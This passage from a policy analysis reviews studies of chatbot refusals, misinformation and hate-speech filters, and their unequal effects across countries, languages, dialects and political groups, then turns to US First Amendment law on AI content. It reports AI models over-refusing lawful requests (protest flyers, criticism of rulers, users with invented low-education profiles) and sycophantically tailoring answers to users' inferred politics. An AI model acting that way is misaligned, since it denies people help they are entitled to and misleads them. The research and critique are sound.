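It is less clear that a safeguard caused the reversals. Some are consistent with one. DeepSeek would not write that China was destabilising the Middle East, and GPT-4o resisted posts against free-speech principles in four cases out of five. Yet GPT-4o also reversed a post claiming that drug arrests in Bali would affect tourism, which no developer has a reason to suppress. The model had to work out the arguments for an answer and then write a post that never mentioned the question, and these convoluted instructions probably caused some reversals by confusing it. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge which side each post took,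 and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so a few reversals may be grading errors.

The Future of Free Speech thinks training data is unlikely to vary much among developers, so it attributes the differences among models more to design choices than to data. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check, because no developer in its study disclosed its training data in useful detail.

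Models refuse even less often when the request is only for information. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia about 421 social issues. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time, and GPT-5 refused less often than its predecessor GPT-4.1 on almost every subject.

Dai and colleagues repeated the test regularly and found changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill to let people sue anyone who mails the pills. The timing doesn't prove a connection. Because of changes like these, a one-off test can be out of date within weeks, even if the developer has not released a new model.

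Evidence on the newest models is thinner. Claude almost never refused a legitimate request in Anthropic's April 2026 election test, but Anthropic wrote the prompts. Anthropic says it is now working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organisations on a broader review of how its models treat free expression. This should give the critics better access but also makes them less independent as judges of Claude.

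### Criticising kings and presidents

The Oversight Board found that models often refuse to write criticism of rulers, especially rulers who punish their critics. Such criticism is mostly opinion, so a rule against misinformation shouldn't affect it.

In March 2026 the Board's researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences among models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were nearly nine times as high for the restrictive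 group. With only ten places in the sample, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 27.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

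Claude Opus 4.1, another of the ten, refused nearly half of the requests about Britain, Chile, Japan and the United States, so it also refused many requests that weren't about autocrats.

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine why the models behaved this way, but the design of its study rules out some explanations. The researchers switched off the cloud services' extra content filters and gave every model the same short instruction to be helpful and do as the user asked, so neither those filters nor the public chatbots' system prompts can be responsible. Blocking by location is unlikely because the requests came from an Australian address. The remaining possible explanations are the text the models learned from, the later training that shapes their behaviour, and deliberate restrictions built into the models.

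Gemini 3 Flash wrote everything requested, while Gemini 3 Pro refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive places, so a company-wide policy of deferring to foreign governments would not explain Google's results. Local speech laws are also an imperfect guide to what the models refuse. Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 48% of them, compared with 8% for the other permissive places. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the state and its leaders, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 wrote every requested flyer about President Erdoğan. The most likely explanation for much of this is that the models learned roughly which subjects are sensitive during training, including criticism of anything connected with China's claims.

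Government-influenced training text may contribute to the problem. *AI chatbots might spread gov't curbs on online speech*, a news report on the Board's study, also describes research by American university scholars that found models built in the United States can pick up foreign speech controls from non-English training data that governments have influenced. The Board asked its questions only in English, so its study doesn't measure how much worse the problem may be in Thai or Chinese.

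Risk to the user is another possible explanation. The flyer prompt began by mentioning a protest in the country, and someone who hands out flyers against the king in Bangkok can go to prison. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation, although flyers are also more obviously political. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, although this one is plausible.

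The Board worries that models will refuse to help demonstrators in Brisbane make a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia, which is legal in Australia. Its researchers did not test exactly that case. The models probably received only a request about a protest in Saudi Arabia, without the Australian address. A follow-up that placed the protest in Brisbane would show whether the models refuse that request too.

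Refusing is a poor way to help even the user in Bangkok. The model could write the flyer, warn about the law, and let the user, who presumably knows Thailand better, decide whether to print it.

### Do the companies' rules pass the Article 19 test?

Refusals are easier to accept if users can read the rule behind them. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues therefore applied the Article 19 test to the misinformation and disinformation rules that the eight companies had published by mid-2025. To pass the legality part, a rule had to define what it prohibited and name the harm that justified prohibiting it.

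None of the companies both defined misinformation or disinformation and fully explained why they restricted it. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral gave at least a rough definition, which the researchers generously accepted. Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI prohibited misinformation or disinformation without defining it. xAI had no such rule and only asked users not to mislead people about where its outputs came from. Some companies mentioned protecting elections or health, but this explained only part of what they restricted.

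Such a rule is clearer when it names the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a developer bans misleading claims about health "that could lead someone to take a dangerous treatment or go without a necessary one". A user can tell that this covers a fake cancer cure but not an argument about the origin of COVID-19. If the developer bans "misleading claims about health" without naming a harm, both the user and whoever trains the model have to guess which claims are covered.

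The same omission meant that no company met the legitimate aim criterion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit on necessity because they had measured refusals or tried to reduce them. That credit was also generous, because measuring how often a model refuses does not show that a milder safeguard would have failed.

Most of the rules have changed since then, with mixed results.

| Company | Rule in mid-2025 | Position in 2026 |
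|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned misinformation without a definition | Names election interference and efforts to keep people from voting |
| Anthropic | Listed several kinds of misleading content | Detailed voting rules; still a broad ban on misleading health and science claims |
| Google | Rough definition; mentioned health | Bars misleading claims about democratic processes, with loose exceptions |
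| Meta | Banned disinformation without a definition | Llama policy still bans it in general terms, as Bernard found in June |
| xAI | No misinformation rule | Bans "materially misrepresenting" evidence and other information |

OpenAI's election rule is now the easiest to defend, because the act it forbids, keeping people from voting, is itself the harm. xAI has moved in the opposite direction, from almost no rule to a broad one. None of the five seems to name a harm for every kind of falsehood it restricts, so the main criticism from 2025 still applies, especially to health and science.

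Companies have one good reason to be vague, because dishonest users can learn from a precise rule exactly what to avoid. This is a better argument for keeping a classifier's settings secret than for leaving a policy undefined, since nobody learns how to deceive voters about polling places from a policy that forbids it.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how the test should apply to chatbots, whose conversations are private and interactive. They chose the test over the First Amendment because the companies serve users worldwide, and the First Amendment protects speech that many other democracies prohibit.

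### The free-speech objection

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group where Mchangama is also a senior fellow, warned that AI could become a "shadow censor". FIRE (2025) imagines a future in which hidden rules suppress dissent and fear of liability discourages speech. Such warnings rest on the argument that chatbots are becoming a main route to information, so their refusals shape public debate, and that developers could prevent the same harms by milder means.

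Half of American adults use chatbots, but few turned to them for information about the midterms. Someone whose chatbot refuses a request can still use a search engine, write the post themselves or try another chatbot. Grok 4, for example, would have written all 40 of the posts that Claude and GPT-5 sometimes declined.

Switching to another model works less well when users don't notice the restriction. Someone who gets a slightly slanted summary instead of a flat refusal has no reason to look elsewhere. Many people also use a model inside another product, such as an office program their employer chose, and can't easily replace it. The Oversight Board's results are worrying because models from five of the six developers sometimes refused the same kind of request, and switching helps less when more of the alternatives share a restriction.

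Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues fear that refusals shape debate, but this is mostly conjecture because the tests measured only what models would write, not what people went on to say or believe. The fear was more reasonable in 2024, when chatbots often wrote for one side only. The public seems less likely to lose sight of a view now that six leading models will explain it to anyone who asks.

Developers can answer that they intend this distinction. A private explanation informs one person who asked for it, whereas a ready-made post is meant for people who didn't. If the post contains a falsehood, thousands of readers may see it without the caveats the chatbot gave its user. That is a fair reason to check the facts in a post more carefully than those in a private answer.

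The risk that a post will spread is a weak reason for a chatbot to refuse to write one that expresses an opinion. If a model lists the best arguments for banning transgender women from women's tournaments but won't turn them into a Facebook post, the user can do so in about two minutes. The refusal inconveniences the user little and protects the public even less. A post also reaches nobody until the user publishes it, on a platform with its own rules. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt made a similar point about hate speech in 2024. They argued that the spread of content was probably less of a concern for chatbots than for social media, yet the chatbots' rules seemed stricter.

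The argument about milder means is also most convincing here. A model can write the post without false statements, as in the COVID-19 example, and safe-completion training already encourages such answers. An outright lie about a polling place may have no milder version worth writing, and the developer should refuse.

Developers might reply that they don't have to choose the least restrictive safeguards, because they have their own right to decide what their products write. This is a strong argument against a government, but it does little to answer customers and critics, because having the right to make a choice doesn't make it a good one.

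MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, argues that Anthropic, as an American company, could reasonably adopt "the American free speech ethic". That standard goes too far for a private product. The First Amendment protects many false statements about vaccines from punishment, but that is no reason for a company to help write them. The group also complains that Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, does little to explain how the model identifies disinformation. This complaint is fair and matches the result of the Article 19 test.

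### Refusals as political bias

Developers have begun to count refusals as faults in their own tests, often as a form of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) introduced one such test. According to The Decoder, it covers five kinds of bias, including dismissing the user's view, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and rejecting political questions without justification. MediaPost reports that such refusals were rare in OpenAI's results.

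Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) a month later. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as for an essay supporting one party's health policy or the other's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded six models' answers on whether they helped both sides equally well, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether they refused.

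| Model | Equally helpful to both sides | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

Anthropic built the test and used its own model to grade the answers, but it also published the prompts and tried other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to GPT-5 sometimes giving a good mark to a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The comparison with other companies' models is rougher, because Claude ran with its full system prompt while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

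Meta's Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, according to company figures cited in the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4's refusal rate was 9%.

These refusal rates depend so much on the request that a single number means little. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of Anthropic's prompts but nearly half of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks about the leaders and institutions of four democracies. The two tests used different system prompts and tasks. Anthropic's example prompts include requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes, but none for protest flyers or social media posts, which Claude has most often declined to write.

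Anthropic's training may be part of the reason. One of the character traits it has used is "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". A Facebook post promoting a view is meant to alter people's political views, and the word "unduly" leaves the model to decide how much influence is too much. A developer that trains a model on this sentence and then counts its refusals as a fault has conflicting aims. Anthropic says it regularly revises these traits.

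Bernard finds it "not obvious" why declining to discuss a political topic is a symptom of bias, unless one accepts a view of free speech and censorship that has become a partisan cause on the right. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", and this timing gives his suspicion some support.

Bernard is right about the logic. A model that refuses 20% of requests from the left and 20% from the right is unhelpful but not biased. A model that refuses none from the left and 10% from the right is biased, even though its overall refusal rate is much lower, at 5% if the requests are evenly divided.

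Refusing both sides equally can still favour one of them. If a chatbot won't discuss immigration with anyone, the party that wants to talk about immigration loses more than its rival. Equal refusals also fail users who wanted a lawful post. Developers are therefore right to count refusals, but "over-refusal" describes the fault better than "bias" does. The figures would be more useful if companies published them separately for each side.

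Companies should also distinguish between a model's refusal to help users speak and its refusal to give its own opinion. The Oversight Board's researchers asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a leader deserved support, and the models declined 41% of these requests for permissive and restrictive places alike. A chatbot that declines to say whom to support doesn't restrict anyone's speech. OpenAI's test counts such opinions as bias when the model presents them as its own, so a model that helps users write a speech for either candidate but endorses neither would avoid this bias while still helping users speak.

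## Do the safeguards burden some groups more than others?

A low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose two groups each send a chatbot 10,000 acceptable requests, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of one group's requests and 2% of the other's. The filter blocks 300 of the 20,000 requests, so the developer can truthfully report that it passes 98.5% of acceptable requests, even though it blocks one group twice as often. The average looks even better when the second group is small. If that group sends only 1,000 of the 20,000 requests, the filter passes almost 99% of the total but still blocks 2% of that group's requests.

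Researchers have found gaps like this, and often much larger ones, mostly in filters for hate speech and other offensive content. Misinformation safeguards can go wrong for the same reasons, but the size of a gap in one kind of filter doesn't reliably predict its size in the other.

### How a neutral filter treats people differently

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. If most examples containing the word "Muslim" are abusive, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Similarly, if most training examples that mention noncitizens are false claims about illegal voting, a misinformation classifier could rate an immigrant group's accurate leaflet on who may vote as likely to be false.

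Classifiers also do worse with language that is rare in their training data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because the filters developers use to clean those datasets remove a disproportionate share of it. Many smaller languages have the same problem.

The people who label examples may misread a dialect they don't speak, and the classifier then learns their mistakes as correct. More data would not help if its labels had the same errors.

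### Hate-speech filters and general filters

The best-known evidence concerns hate speech. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by paid workers. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. But it missed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English. A public toxicity tool gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, though the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English.

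Sap and colleagues then asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets. They told some workers which dialect each tweet was probably in, and those workers were less likely to think that a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. Their average rating was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for workers who were not told. So part of the bias came from the labelling, and telling workers the likely dialect reduced it.

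These were simple classifiers by today's standards, but the problem persists. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model has a higher false positive rate for African American English than for standard American English at almost every threshold. A developer therefore can't close the gap just by making the filter more lenient for everyone.

The filters that companies sell for use with generative AI have similar faults, although they don't always affect the groups people expect. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five moderation services on more than half a million comments and other texts, including film and television plots. They tagged texts about any of nine identity groups. For each group, they divided the false positive rate by the rate for all texts, so a result of 2 means that a service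 wrongly flagged texts about that group at twice its overall rate. For services that return only scores, they compared typical scores instead.

Most of the services had a ratio of 2 or 3 for at least one group. Texts about non-Christian religions did badly on every service, and filters tended to flag them as hateful. Texts about disability were more likely to be flagged as self-harm. Texts about men and white people also had high ratios on some services. Anthropic's moderation prompt, for example, wrongly flagged roughly 25% of the generative-AI texts about men, compared with 8% of all generative-AI texts. Violence was the most common theme in a sample of wrongly flagged plots, so the filters may have flagged texts about men more because they described violent action films than because they were about men.

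The burden here falls on people who write about a group, whether or not they belong to it. The five services' mistakes often affected political speech, although none of the services was a misinformation filter. The researchers read 50 comments that OpenAI's filter had wrongly flagged, and 42 were about politics.

A model can make the same mistake without a separate filter. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a small Llama 3 model that refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" because its answer might seem discriminatory.

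### Refusals that depend on the user

Some models' refusal rates also depend on who is asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, opened conversations with GPT-3.5 by introducing an invented user, then made a sensitive request. The model was more likely to refuse requests for forbidden or illegal information when the user was young, female or Asian-American. Refusals also varied with the user's favourite American football team, and Los Angeles Chargers fans got more refusals than most.

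ChatGPT wrote the introductions, so the experiment partly measured how the model responded to its own stereotypes. For instance, the Asian-American users always mentioned the country their family had come from, while the white users often didn't. There were also only five introductions for each identity. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not for others, which was a sensible way to find differences but makes them look larger than they would be in ordinary use.

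*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Although it had answered such questions correctly for other users, in one refusal it wrote that the subject seemed to be outside the user's experience in a small village and that it didn't want to mislead them.

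GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often, so the cause of the refusals seems to be specific to Claude. But all three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately when the user had little education or was not a native speaker. These users were invented too, and the biographies were close to caricature. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations may gradually collect the same information. The models are more than two years old, and a developer could easily repeat the test on a current one.

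### Misinformation safeguards across countries and languages

The most direct test of misinformation safeguards, *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), compares countries and languages. Native speakers collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned them into 440 requests for news articles. The researchers could then change the country in a request, giving a model the same false claim about the United States and about Yemen. Llama 3.3 wrote the article for 65.6% of the English requests about the United States, 82.0% of those about Yemen and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. It also responded differently depending on the language, writing 69% of the false articles about Nigeria when asked in English and all of them when asked in Nepali.

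Khan and colleagues also tried a stricter safeguard, which searched the web for each claim and told the model to refuse if trusted sources did not support the claim. This reduced false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones. Without the search, Llama had written articles for nearly all of the 400 requests based on true claims. The fact-checking was most accurate for claims about the United States and remained poor in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little material online.

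A rule that lets a model write only what reliable sources confirm has a disparate impact, even though it sounds neutral. An American who wants an article about a flooded road can probably meet the condition, but someone in a Cameroonian town whose newspaper isn't online can't. Khan and colleagues suggest a similar rule with an exception for verified journalists, which would not help a local farmers' association. A better rule would treat claims that sources contradict differently from claims that the search merely failed to confirm, and let the model write the second kind with a note that it had found no source.

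Restrictions on political questions can also vary by language. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English.

### Voting information in Spanish

De la Fuente and colleagues found that 55% of Spanish answers to ordinary voting questions were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong, compared with 12% in English. With 900 answers in each language, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was smallest for GPT-5.5, which scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, and much larger for Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 61% and 38%.

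Omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy. A Spanish answer might explain how to register but leave out the deadline, or fail to mention that a voter without identification could cast a provisional ballot. Literal translation also caused some confusion, such as between a polling place and a county election office. Even on the simple question of whether people can vote by mail in their state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

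The models rejected false claims about elections almost as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%). But they pointed the user to an official source in 81% of the English responses to those claims and only 69% of the Spanish ones. That safeguard is supposed to help when the rest of the answer is inadequate, but it was missing more often in Spanish, where the answers were worse.

The redirect calculation used for English voters gives a different result with the Spanish figures. If *k* is again the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a complete one, answering in Spanish is worth 0.55 − 0.18*k*. The table shows what share of people would have to find the correct answer after a redirect for redirecting to be as good as answering.

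| Harm of a wrong answer (*k*) | English | Spanish |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 71% | 55% |
| 1 | 59% | 37% |
| 3 | 35% | 1% |

If one wrong answer cancels out three complete ones, a redirect that helped 2% of Spanish speakers would be slightly better than the chatbots' answers. This assumes that incomplete answers, about 27% of the Spanish total, are worthless. If each were worth half a complete answer, a redirect would have to help about 15% of Spanish speakers, rather than 1%, to match the chatbots' answers.

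A redirect in Spanish therefore doesn't have to work very well to be better than an answer, but if the official page is only in English, Spanish speakers could still find the information far less often than English speakers. Suppose *k* is 3, and half of English speakers find the answer on the official page but only a fifth of Spanish speakers do. Redirecting would be better than answering for both groups, but the gap between them would only shrink from 34 points to 30. A link to a page in Spanish could close much of that gap. The case for redirecting is strongest when a chatbot has found no source, because fewer than one in ten Spanish answers were complete in those cases.

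### When the safeguards are too weak

Weak or missing safeguards can have a disparate impact, although people usually raise disparate impact as an objection to strict ones. A developer that releases a safeguard once it works in English is following a neutral rule, but people who speak other languages get less protection as a result. Loosening a safeguard for everyone may also affect some groups more than others, because people who spread election lies have often targeted Black and Spanish-speaking voters.

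Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that checks requests before a model answers them, flagged 42.6% of Khan and colleagues' requests involving false claims in English but only 9.1% in Igbo. It flagged 50.3% in Urdu, so English speakers did not always get the most protection. These figures cover only false claims, so a classifier that flagged half of all Urdu requests, whether the claims were true or false, would get about the same result.

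Researchers need to measure both kinds of error to tell the difference. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both for five openly available hate-speech and safety filters in eleven languages. They tested the filters on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply condemning it, and on hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table shows two of the filters: a simple list of offensive words, and Qwen3Guard 8B, a language model trained to screen requests.

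| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 36.5% | 62.9% | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

Both filters had the fewest false positives for Hindi speakers, but they also missed most of the hateful Hindi sentences. The word list never flagged Hindi speakers because it contained Hindi words only in Hindi script, and Qwen3Guard missed more than three-quarters of the hateful sentences. The larger Qwen3Guard 8B was much better than the smaller version at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

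The study used Qwen3Guard outside its main purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. The results are still a good reason to distrust any claim of fairness based on a single error rate.

### Are conservatives treated worse?

Many American conservatives believe that misinformation rules fall mainly on them. Evidence for this should meet the same standard as the evidence about dialect, by comparing how often a safeguard blocks *acceptable* requests from each political side.

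Total numbers of blocked posts don't meet that standard. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) cites several analyses in which American conservatives were more likely than people on the left to share untrustworthy information. Suppose supporters of two parties each send 10,000 requests, of which 100 are deceptive on one side and 200 on the other. A filter that catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 189 requests from the first party and 278 from the second. Honest supporters of both parties face the same 1% risk of having a request blocked, even though the second party's total is 47% higher.

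Conservatives can fairly reply that the people who decided which sources were untrustworthy may be biased, as the workers who labelled tweets in 2019 were. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that two major American fact-checkers identified more false statements from one party than the other, but its data could not show whether the checkers were biased or one side produced more falsehoods. Unequal totals are therefore a reason to investigate, but they neither prove bias nor rule it out.

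Experiments avoid this problem by keeping the request the same and changing the user. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 refused as follows:

| Invented user | Request for a conservative position | Request for a liberal position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conservative | 44% | 68% |
| Liberal | 76% | 40% |

The model mostly refused to give people arguments they would probably disagree with. If users asked for conservative and liberal positions equally often, it would refuse conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%. It refused requests for conservative positions slightly more often overall (60% versus 54%), but the two sets of requests were not matched, so the conservative ones may have been more extreme.

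Newer tests also find that the user's politics affect how models respond, though the effect varies by model. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems in which scripted users differed only in their politics. When users asked for its position on abortion, Claude gave one to strongly conservative users 35% of the time, but did not tend to agree with them, and gave one to almost nobody else. Grok adapted its answers to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, while GPT agreed with everybody. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues put political survey questions to ten models. The answers moved towards the user's side when a biography identified the user as liberal or conservative.

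These differences are weak evidence for or against the conservative complaint, because both studies asked models for their own opinions. A user who doesn't get the chatbot's opinion on abortion can still get help writing about it. A stronger test would ask models for matched campaign posts or leaflets. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often models gave both sides of a political issue equal help. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% or 91%, while Grok 4.3 scored 53%. The score does not show which side got less help.

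Models adapt their answers to the apparent politics of the person asking, so claims that they lean left need some care. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models given no information about the asker inferred that the asker preferred the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The figure was 87% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat and 19% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Some of the lean in a standard test may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to please a researcher they assume is liberal. A conservative who has told the chatbot about their politics may get quite different answers.

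### Comparing the remedies

Developers have to test by group first, because they can't correct a gap they haven't measured. This takes more data than one might expect. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 examples per language would show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages by chance alone. They recommend about 200 examples per language to detect a ten-point gap and 800 to detect a five-point one. Detecting the difference between 1% and 2% in the example at the start would take about 2,300 acceptable requests from each group.

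The tests also have to suit the language. A developer that searched responses only for "I'm sorry" would miss refusals in Greek. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which examines whether models' political balance changes with the language of the prompt, uses a separate list of refusal phrases for each language and checks every match by hand.

When a developer finds that a filter has a higher false positive rate for one group than for another, the quickest correction is to set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose that raising the threshold for the group with the higher rate reduces its false positives from 2% to 1%, but also reduces the share of deceptive requests the filter catches from 90% to 80%. If the group sends 10,000 acceptable requests and ten deceptive ones, the change lets through 100 more acceptable requests and one more deceptive one. That is probably worth it, unless the deceptive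 request produces a fake polling-place notice that reaches thousands of the group's own members.

Setting a different filter threshold for each language is fairly practical because the system can detect which language the user is writing in. Thresholds by dialect are harder to defend, since the system would have to infer something close to race, and a deceiver could imitate the dialect to get more lenient treatment. Thresholds by politics would be worse. If a filter can hardly distinguish harmful from harmless text, as in Arabic, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

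In those cases the classifier needs better examples, and native speakers should write or check them. This needn't be expensive. The small safety classifiers in *AfriGuard* (2026), trained on English and African-language data, performed competitively with much larger models, although they still did better in English. Jigsaw, a Google unit that has worked on identity bias for years, had the smallest gaps of the five services that Proebsting and colleagues tested. Training can also make models help different political sides more equally. The method in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* raised one model's test score from 82% to 98% and eliminated its refusals on that test. Some federal officials, however, regard such corrections as a form of bias.

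If refusals depend on the user's identity, a developer could have the model decide whether to answer before it sees the user's profile. This would suit questions about science or voting rules but would be a mistake for medical questions, where a safe answer may depend on the user's age or whether they are pregnant.

Appeals help individuals but do little to close the gap between groups. If a tenth of the blocked users in the original example appeal and all of them win, 90 people in one group and 180 in the other remain blocked. The second group also has to file twice as many appeals, and if its members are less comfortable with the language of the form, fewer of them will appeal. Developers would get more out of appeals by counting the successful ones by language and subject, because each is a request that the classifier got wrong.

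## Can the law require labels or ban deceptive AI content?

When a chatbot blocks a lawful request, the user can complain only to the company, but someone whom a state penalises for a deceptive video can go to court. Several people in the United States have done so and won. Federal judges have blocked laws on AI fakes in California and Montana, at least for the people who sued. A ban in Minnesota has survived so far, mainly because one opponent waited too long to challenge it. The European Union and several Asian countries require labels on AI content in general. An American legislature could probably copy only some of those rules.

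### When the First Amendment protects a lie

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served, and a federal law made his lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck down that law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Six of the nine justices agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, even if the speaker knows it is.

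Governments can still punish some lies, such as defamation, fraud, perjury and impersonating an official. Most of these do a specific harm to someone or bring the liar a material gain. States can probably also punish lies about how to vote, such as knowingly circulating a false notice that a polling place has moved. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states can prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. States have much less power to punish someone for inventing a quotation from a candidate, unless the quotation is defamatory.

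For other speech, a court asks whether the rule depends on content. A ban on fake videos of candidates does, while a limit on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. applies whatever is being said. A rule that depends on content normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. This resembles the necessity part of the Article 19 test, but the burden of proof is heavier and few laws survive. A rule that punishes criticism but not praise is even less likely to survive, because it favours a viewpoint.

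### What a government can make people say

A compulsory label makes people say something they might not choose to say, and the legal test depends on who has to say it. Governments have the most freedom to require labels from companies that are selling something. They can require a purely factual and uncontroversial notice, provided it is justified and not too burdensome. But in August 2025 a federal judge stopped new lawsuits to enforce California's cancer warning on cosmetics containing titanium dioxide, because the warning was controversial and not purely factual, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025).

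Notices about who paid for a campaign advertisement face a stricter test, and a required label on an individual's political joke faces strict scrutiny. A requirement to use the same words can therefore be lawful in one context and unlawful in another. Requiring every image generator to record "made with AI" in its files would mostly disclose a fact about a product, while requiring a satirist to display those words across a video would change the satire.

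Courts are still deciding how much AI developers must disclose. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, and a district court declined to block it. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

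Courts have treated a video that a person makes with AI as that person's speech, as they would a film made with any other tool. It is much less clear whether a chatbot's own answer is speech, and if so, whose speech it is.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, let most of the case go ahead and wrote that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide in that case whether the chatbot's output is speech.

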